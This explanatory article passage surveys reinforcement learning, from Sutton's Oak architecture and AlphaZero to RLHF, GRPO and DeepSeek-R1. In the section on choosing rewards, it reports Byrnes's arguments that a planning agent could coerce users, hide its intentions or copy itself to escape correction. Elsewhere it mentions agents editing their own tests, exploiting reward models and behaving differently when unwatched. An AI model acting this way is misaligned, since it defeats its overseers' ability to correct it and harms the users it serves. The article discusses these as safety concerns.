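Oak, short for "options and knowledge", is meant to combine these methods in one agent. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists three special features. All the components learn continually, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in five moves. Consider a household robot that earns reward for keeping plants healthy and loses some for using energy or breaking things:

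1. **It makes a feature.** The robot already has one signal for a closed hand and another for a heavy load on its arm. It combines them into a feature that is close to 1 when it is carrying a full watering can. Reward often follows, so the feature ranks highly.
2. **It poses a subtask.** The robot sets itself the problem of making this feature high, while still counting its ordinary rewards and losses along the way.
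3. **It learns an option.** By practising, it learns to fetch the can, take it to the tap and fill it. It also learns to stop once the can is full.
4. **It learns a model of the option.** The model predicts the result of the whole skill: from the living room, the robot loses 3 units of reward on the way and ends up with a full can nine times out of ten.
5. **It plans with the model.** The robot compares the predicted result with those of its other options, without having to simulate every movement of its arm.

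The robot keeps counting ordinary rewards in the second move because some ways of filling the can do more harm than good. In a simplified form, its score for the subtask is

score = rewards on the way + bonus × feature at the end

Suppose the bonus is 10 and the feature ends at 1. A careful route uses 3 units of energy and scores 7. A shortcut uses only 2, but the robot knocks over a vase and loses another 6, so the shortcut scores 2. A subtask that rewarded only speed would teach the robot to take the shortcut.

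For the last move, suppose the robot expects 20 units of future reward if it has a full can and 4 if it doesn't. The option is worth −3 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 15.4, so the robot should fetch water. If it has just rained, a full can adds nothing, so both situations are worth 4 and the option is worth only 1. The robot can then leave the can alone without unlearning how to fill it.

Once the robot has the option, it can make further features from what happens next, such as holding the full can beside a dry plant, and repeat the same steps with them. Oak also tracks how useful everything is. If planning never uses the watering-can model, the agent should eventually delete it along with its option and subtask, and try another feature. Konidaris's robot derived its symbols from skills it already had, whereas Oak derives skills from features and then uses the skills' usefulness to decide which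 features to keep.

Sutton and colleagues also propose an "option keyboard", on which each key stands for one subtask. The agent can press several keys together like a chord, for example to hold a full can and be near the balcony door. With 20 on/off keys, it could specify more than a million combinations, but it may not be able to learn to carry out so many of them well.

### What Sutton's group and Oak Lab have demonstrated

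Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues tested the last four moves together in a 2022 paper on Step 10. In small grid worlds, their agents turned a chosen feature into a subtask, learned an option and its model, and used both to plan. Options that respected the original reward were much more likely to help planning than several alternatives, including options that took the shortest path to a doorway. This supports an important part of Oak's design, but the researchers didn't test that part with an agent that invented its own features in a large, changing world.

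At a 2025 talk, Sutton rated the progress on each part of Oak. According to notes by the blogger galtay, the ratings ranged from "seems done" to having many ideas but no specific proposal, and some parts needed only reliable continual deep learning. The Tech reported that at the May 2026 lecture, Sutton said the lack of such learning was the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of Oak. He also listed creating new features from existing ones as an unsolved problem. Making the first watering-can feature is therefore the least developed of the five moves, although the other four depend on it.

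In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab in Toronto. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, which introduced NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks. In the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in a noisy stream, while the standard training method also fit the noise. This result extends the work on Steps 1 and 2 but doesn't demonstrate options, learned models or planning.

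Oak Lab eventually hopes to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, while the agent learns and plans, The Next Web reports. In the interview, Javed said this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. He expects better hardware and algorithms to make it possible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this estimate by assuming that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years. The lab would then need an algorithm that could run the agent on 2,000 watts today. Over five years the improvement is tenfold, so the algorithm would need to run it on 200 watts today.

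Cole (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* that in November 2026 Javed announced a funding round co-led by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. The investors did not disclose the amount.

### Sutton's dispute with the language-model approach

Sutton has called large-scale pretraining and language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what people say and do but not what will happen in the world. A model can answer a question about what it expects, but it doesn't change its weights when events turn out differently. Sutton also says that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it has no effect on the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so nothing can count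 as prior knowledge.

Patel replied that pretraining gives RL a starting point, because the model already gets some answers right. Developers can then give the model a goal such as solving mathematics problems, and one such model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

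Patel has the better argument about goals and prior knowledge. Sutton's objection applies only to pretraining, because a model that developers train further with RL has a reward like any other agent. Text can also supply knowledge that an agent can test through experience. A robot may learn from a cookbook that water boils at 100 degrees and later check this with a thermometer. Sutton's stronger point is that text can't contain everything an agent needs to know about its own body or an unfamiliar workplace.

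He conceded to Patel that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and then using more scalable methods. He expects this approach to fail because researchers have repeatedly become committed to using human knowledge and neglected the scalable methods. This is a prediction about how researchers will behave, so it gives no technical reason why a pretrained model couldn't be a good starting point.

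They also disagreed about how much people learn by imitation. Sutton pointed out that nobody shows infants which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that people have to learn it by copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning and learning to predict. He thinks researchers who understood a squirrel would be very close to understanding human intelligence. That may be true of movement and perception, but many definitions of human-level AI emphasise science, engineering and office work, where people depend heavily on what others have written down.

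In the 2026 interview, Sutton praised language models as a scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no method for measuring this. The remark is more generous than "dead end", but the two are compatible because a system can master one part of intelligence without leading to the rest.

Sutton attributes much of the rest of intelligence to learning a world model and planning with it. He told his interviewers that the field had no system that did both, but MuZero and V-JEPA 2 do. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. His argument is least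 convincing where a computer can evaluate the outputs, for example by checking a proof or running a program.

Another reply to Sutton is that models already learn from their context, the text they are currently working on. Patel gave the example of a model that notices its approach to a problem is wrong and tries another. Sutton didn't accept this as learning from surprise. Javed later explained that new context changes a model's temporary state, while the weights determine how the model responds to it. To illustrate what this leaves out, he described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but some learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. Learning in context may be enough to pick up a new colleague's preferences or an unfamiliar programming tool, but it is much less certain that it could replace years of practice at a skill unlike anything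 in the training data.

Developers can also update a model's weights after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Cursor reported that it trains Tab with RL on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, and that it needs only about two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed agreed that this is continual learning, but objected that Cursor pools data from a great many people, so one user can't teach a personal copy something specific.

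Javed also said he has no objection to pretraining and mainly disagrees with stopping the learning afterwards. But he doesn't think developers could just update an existing language model with Oak Lab's algorithms. The model would have to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, so he would train a new one from scratch. Researchers could test this by adding learned step sizes to an existing model and measuring how much it forgets as it learns from a single user.

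## Learning in games and simulated worlds, from AlphaZero to Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed distrust simulators because the real world is much more complex. Yet the best-known successes of RL came from games, where the simulator is the entire environment. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play*, experts had expected this to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves in about 160,000 games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. David Silver, who led the project, later built versions that learned without human games.

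### How AlphaZero teaches itself

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in December 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so its advice is useless at first. AlphaZero improves it by repeating five steps:

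1. The search program explores what could follow from the current position, making 800 tries per move during training. Each try follows one line of play to a position it hasn't examined yet and gets the network's value for it. The program includes this value in the running average for every move along the line.
2. AlphaZero picks a move at random, favouring the moves that the search tried most often.
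3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, then stores each position with the search's counts and the final result.
4. The training program adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's counts and its values closer to the final results.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

During each try, the search follows the move with the highest score:

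score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B. The search has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 20 times, with an average of 0.05. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. With c = 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and B scores 0.05 + 0.4 × 10/21, or about 0.24. The search tries B next, despite its lower average value, because it has tried B far fewer times.

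Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the final result and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is its share of the search's tries and p is the network's probability. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 but the search spent 560 of its 800 tries on it, training raises the 0.1 towards 0.7. The search can correct the network because a mistake is often easier to recognise a few moves later. The final result ties the evaluations of both the network and the search to actual wins and losses, without which they could be consistent with each other but wrong.

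### Results with and without human games

The most direct comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only version that DeepMind published two months before AlphaZero. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

| Program | Started from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
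| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, it beat Master, a version that had learned from human games, by 89 to 11. Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games were not the only difference. For a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. It played better than the self-taught network at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within a day.

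The last row shows how much AlphaGo Zero depended on search. Without it, the network was slightly weaker than the 2015 program. RL had produced good intuition, but most of the advantage over people came from combining that intuition with exact calculation of where each move would lead.

In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it was much better at choosing which ones to examine. These results show that a program can reach superhuman skill in some difficult games without human examples.

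### MuZero's learned rules and AlphaStar's human replays

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the rules with a learned world model. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move changes that list, and a third uses the list to estimate the best moves and the final result. The search works on these lists. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

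MuZero planned without being given the game's rules, but its training still relied on them. It played its practice games in the real environment, which determined which moves were legal and who had won. Planning also did not solve the problem of finding rare rewards, since MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, as DQN had.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed human data as well as RL. StarCraft players see only part of the map and act in real time, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players, and RL then raised it to grandmaster level, above 99.8% of them. Throughout RL, the team also discouraged AlphaStar from straying too far from human play and gave it extra rewards for following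 human opening strategies. They found that human data was critical to good performance because random play almost never produces a sensible strategy.

An agent that plays only against its latest version can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, it would learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. DeepMind kept old versions of AlphaStar as opponents and trained other agents only to exploit the main agents' weaknesses.

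### Why games are so suitable

A game program can practise millions of times quickly and with little risk, and it practises on the same game it will later play. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. At an hour per game, a person playing day and night would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Nobody can test a drug or a business strategy that many times, and a mistake in the real world may be impossible to undo.

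Games also have a clear score. A company could treat profit as its score, but profit may come years after a decision and depends on competitors, interest rates and luck. People may not even agree on what to measure when judging whether an explanation is good or a settlement is fair.

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so it stays at the right strength. The result of an even match carries one bit of information, but if the learner loses 99 times in 100, a result carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Few other tasks adjust their difficulty in this way. Teachers and textbooks do it for students, but for a robot in a new factory, every job may be either trivial or far too hard.

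Even in Go, self-play leaves programs with weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find them in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their program, which amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by setting up circular groups of stones that KataGo misjudged. Self-play had probably produced few such positions, because strong players have no reason to create them.

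Simulation has also worked for some physical skills. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported on Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly by RL in simulation. They corrected the simulator with a small amount of real flight data. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. The task was narrow and its physics were well understood. Simulating a hospital or a negotiation would be much harder, because the simulator would have to predict how people behave.

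### Training on millions of tasks

DeepMind's XLand project tested whether agents trained on enough different games would learn skills that carry over to new ones. In 2021 the team built a three-dimensional world in which a program could generate new landscapes, objects and goals. The goals were relations, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid", and some games involved cooperation or competition with other agents. The agents played about 700,000 different games. The program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them, much as self-play in Go gives a player an opponent of its own strength.

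The final agents earned at least some reward on every generated test task except a few that even people could not do. They also managed some hand-designed games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they failed at a hard new task, about 30 minutes of extra training often helped far more than training a new agent from scratch. But earning some reward is a low standard. DeepMind often saw agents move objects around until they happened to meet the goal, which is a useful general habit but involves little planning.

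A 2023 successor, AdA, learned new tasks through repeated attempts without changing its weights, by keeping what had worked in memory. On hand-designed tasks, it improved within minutes, about as fast as human players. Both projects are good evidence that training on a wide range of tasks makes RL agents more flexible. The new tasks had the same physics and the same kinds of objects and goals as the training tasks, so skill carried over only to new combinations of familiar elements. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, can follow instructions in commercial games it has never trained on. It is built on the language model Gemini, so much of this ability comes from pretraining.

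### AlphaProof, a mixed case

Mathematics can provide some of the same conditions as a game. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game, in which each move is a proof step and the player wins when Lean accepts the whole proof.

Thomas Hubert and colleagues described AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. They pretrained a network on computer code and mathematical text, then trained it on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. Another model translated around a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean. Some of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. It used an AlphaZero-style search and learned from the proofs it found. For the hardest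 problems, it generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. Mathematics has no opponent to provide tasks of suitable difficulty, so the variants served that purpose.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve a problem, while contestants had nine hours for the whole exam. On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, it solved about a third with a short search and 58% after long training on variants of the problems.

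AlphaProof learned what proofs look like in pretraining, then learned through RL to find proofs it had not been shown. Its success is strong evidence that RL can add a lot to a pretrained model when a computer can check the answers, but it doesn't show whether an agent that began with no human mathematics could have done the same.

### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as an example of what they want. They write that it started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. They expect human data to contribute less and less, since AI developers have already used most of the best material, and it can't contain discoveries that people haven't made. They also think researchers gave up too much in moving from games to language models. Human examples reduced the need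 for exploration, human ratings reduced the need for value functions, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models and multi-step skills.

The agents they describe would live in a continuous stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health agent, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and learn which advice worked. It might recommend something unpleasant this week because it has learned that the benefit appears a year later.

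Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning they come from the consequences of an action. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the reward reflects only what the expert already believes, but if people eat the cake and report how it tastes, the agent can learn that the expert was wrong. Silver and Sutton list many possible signals, including exam results, profit, energy use and error rates.

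They also want agents to plan in ways that don't have to resemble human thought. A system trained to imitate the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained events as the work of spirits, and further imitation would never have led it to modern physics. It would have had to make predictions, act on them and notice when they failed. Like Sutton's other objections to imitation, this argument shows that a system needs correction from the world, but not that human knowledge is a bad place to start.

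### The problem of choosing the reward

Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could direct such an agent through a neural network that chooses and combines the measured signals to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination would then change over time based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

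Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with them that the most powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but he objects that nobody knows a reward that would make such an agent safe. A powerful enough agent could earn more of the fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise forever than by giving good advice. If the reward also depends on satisfaction, the agent can gain by pressuring the user to report it. Byrnes supposes that the network can combine 100 signals, and argues that if every combination would lead to dangerous behaviour, a clever method for switching between them would not help.

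On a DeepMind podcast, Silver suggested that feedback would prevent the worst outcomes. An agent that was making too many paperclips would notice that people were distressed and change what it was optimising. He added that an enormous amount of research was still needed. Byrnes thinks this relies on correcting the agent after it has acted, which works only while the agent can't prevent the correction. An agent that plans well could predict that people will try to stop it, and hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer before they do.

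One reply is that companies have to deal with reward cheating anyway, since customers won't pay for a programming agent that edits its own tests. Byrnes accepts that ordinary debugging works now and will probably keep working for a while, but expects it to fail once agents can plan around it. The essay concedes that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, but argues that rewards can be corrected gradually and that the time needed for physical experiments would slow an agent's progress.

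Byrnes believes that a suitable reward probably exists, so this argument doesn't rule out RL producing human-level AI. But an agent that learns to shake a step counter, like the kitchen robot that destroys the utensils, earns its reward without gaining the intended ability.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company with a more extreme aim than the essay's. It wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, from basic motor skills to major scientific advances. The company said in a statement published by Google Cloud (2026) that it expects the system to rediscover language, mathematics and science without relying on human data, and then go beyond them. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for the investor Sequoia, describes the method as using no pretraining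 and no imitation. If the method worked, it would be the clearest evidence so far that RL is sufficient.

Ineffable Intelligence has given few details of its method. NVIDIA, which is helping to design the company's computing systems, describes a continuous loop in which agents act, observe, receive a score and update. The agents' experience will be very different from human language and may require new kinds of network. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents will learn in simulated worlds. None of these accounts explains what the worlds will contain or where the rewards will come from.

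Agents trained without human data still depend on human knowledge, because people have to design the simulator. If it contains realistic physics, tools and other agents, its designers have already decided much of what there is to discover. Agents in such a world might invent a language, but it wouldn't be English, so they would still have to learn from people before they could work with them. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, written by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues for the investor EQT Ventures, points out that evolution had no earlier intelligence to imitate. But evolution took place in the real world, while Ineffable's agents will learn only in a simulator.

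Silver also seems to disagree with Sutton about simulation. Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton considers synthetic data "a big mistake". XLand partly supports Sutton's view, since its agents became flexible only within the kind of world their designers had built.

There is a similar disagreement about safety. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Mhatre, an investor, suggests that Silver's approach may produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on human behaviour. Silver says researchers will be able to see what behaviour emerges. Byrnes would expect the opposite, because language models get much of their apparent kindness from human text, and an agent that learned only from reward would not. Watching the agent would help only if it behaved the same way when it believed nobody was watching.

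In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It was Europe's largest ever seed round, or first major round of funding. Ashurst, a law firm that advised Google on the deal, lists Google, Sequoia, Lightspeed, NVIDIA and Index Ventures among the investors. Google and NVIDIA are also suppliers, since Ineffable plans to run one of the largest clusters of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips on Google's cloud.

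In September the company named six new staff members cofounders. Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, and Lasse Espeholt had helped build Google's weather models. Alexandre Laterre had been head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham came from Flying Fish, an early investor. Constantin sees this as an attempt to rebuild a particular DeepMind team. The company's team has unusual experience of large-scale RL, but AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for a method without human data because it was first trained on human games.

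Oh, who leads the company's work on RL, had also helped to develop a way for a program to discover its own learning rule. Oh, Silver and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in October 2025, while working at DeepMind. Their system used a learning rule to train many agents at once and kept adjusting the rule so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than the best rules designed by people, and it also worked well in environments that weren't used to discover it. This is an advance towards RL that depends less on its designers, but the environments were still games with scores.

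Ineffable had no product in June, when *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on its computing deal, and it still had none in September. By early December it had apparently published no experiments either, so outsiders could not yet tell whether its agents had learned anything that DeepMind's earlier agents had not.

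## Reinforcement learning applied to pretrained language models

Ineffable Intelligence's plan to do without human data is unusual, since most RL in the AI industry now starts from a pretrained language model. Early supporters such as Sutton expected agents to learn about the world mainly from their own experience, with reward guiding them from the start. RL instead became a second stage of training, for models that could already write essays and computer programs.

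Text generation fits the definitions of RL easily, as Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds one token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. An episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit. The reward usually comes only then, although developers can score individual steps.

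### Learning from human preferences

The first widely used method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better. OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3 in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

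probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. In the last stage, RL adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

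RLHF depends on what people can judge, and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run in which the reward model's helpfulness score kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests.

### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward replaces the learned judge with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) names three early demonstrations: the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu, OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published its method in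 detail.

These checks are more limited than the word "verifiable" suggests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it found their correctness difficult to determine. AlphaProof avoided this problem by writing its proofs in Lean. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a model that guesses would get between 12.5% and 25% of them right and earn the same reward for those answers as it would for sound reasoning.

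### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to the same question. They differ because the model picks each token partly by chance.
2. The check gives each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
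4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

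| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Rare successes and rare failures therefore have large effects. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a right answer contains a clever step and a pointless detour, training makes both more likely. Training can separate the two only over many groups, where the clever step should appear in right answers more often than the detour does.

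Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. For each answer, GRPO maximises

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

The ratio w is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and "clip" keeps w within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, raising a right answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further credit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

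GRPO is a simplified form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method for RLHF. PPO also trains a value function, usually a network about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward from each point in an answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, points out that this saves memory but often requires developers to sample far more answers per prompt.

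Shao and colleagues first tested GRPO with a learned reward model, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO on the same kind of problem. PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. In this test, PPO did best when each token was scored by the final result, without the main idea of temporal-difference learning, which is to use value estimates for later tokens to correct those for earlier ones.

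### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model learns nothing about the task from such groups, since only the penalty for moving away from the reference copy remains. Its remedy is to collect answers with non-zero advantages until there are enough for an update. This makes each update more useful, but the model still can't learn from problems it never solves.

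The table shows how often a group of 16 answers would include at least one right answer.

| Model's chance of a right answer | Groups with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% |

The first row is based on R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics exam before RL, assuming that every problem is equally hard. The last row is approximately the chance of getting through the twenty states with two doors each. A model with random weights, choosing from 100,000 possible tokens, would do far worse, producing a particular five-token answer on average once in 10²⁵ attempts. Pretraining makes this kind of RL possible by making right answers common enough to find.

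DeepSeek's failures support this. It first tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the exam. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large model, but it also used RL successfully on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. After RL, that model scored 22.3% on the 2024 exam, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. A model's relevant knowledge therefore seems to matter as well as its size.

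### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions between pretraining and RL. During RL, the company prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part, and rewarded it separately for correct answers and for using the markers properly. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it expected the language model to exploit them.

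At each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024, an American exam for strong high-school mathematics students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length directly. The model increasingly checked its work, went back and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent after about training step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as an example of a model discovering how to reason without being taught.

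The results support a more cautious reading, that RL probably made useful habits much more common, whatever their origin. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The sudden rise in the use of "wait" came at about the same time. In March 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote self-correcting passages before RL. DeepSeek also says that its pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. But RL also improved Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and so can't have copied the long reasoning of models like o1.

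Liu's group also found that the training formula itself may encourage long answers. The 2024 version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a model can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. For example, an advantage of −0.58 amounts to −0.0058 per token over 100 tokens but −0.00058 over 1,000. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* omits this division, so it is unclear how much the effect contributed to R1-Zero's long answers.

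R1-Zero was also hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, R1, in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on thousands of readable examples. R1-Zero had written most of the underlying reasoning, which people and another model then rewrote.
2. It applied RL with verifiable rewards and a small reward for staying in one language.
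3. It trained on about 800,000 examples, including selected correct answers from the previous stage and examples of writing and other general tasks.
4. It applied RL again, adding learned rewards for helpfulness and safety near the end.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), automatic checks come first to establish reasoning safely, and preference rewards come last because they are easily exploited. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 training steps.

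| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| Following exact instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| General requests (win rate against another model) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

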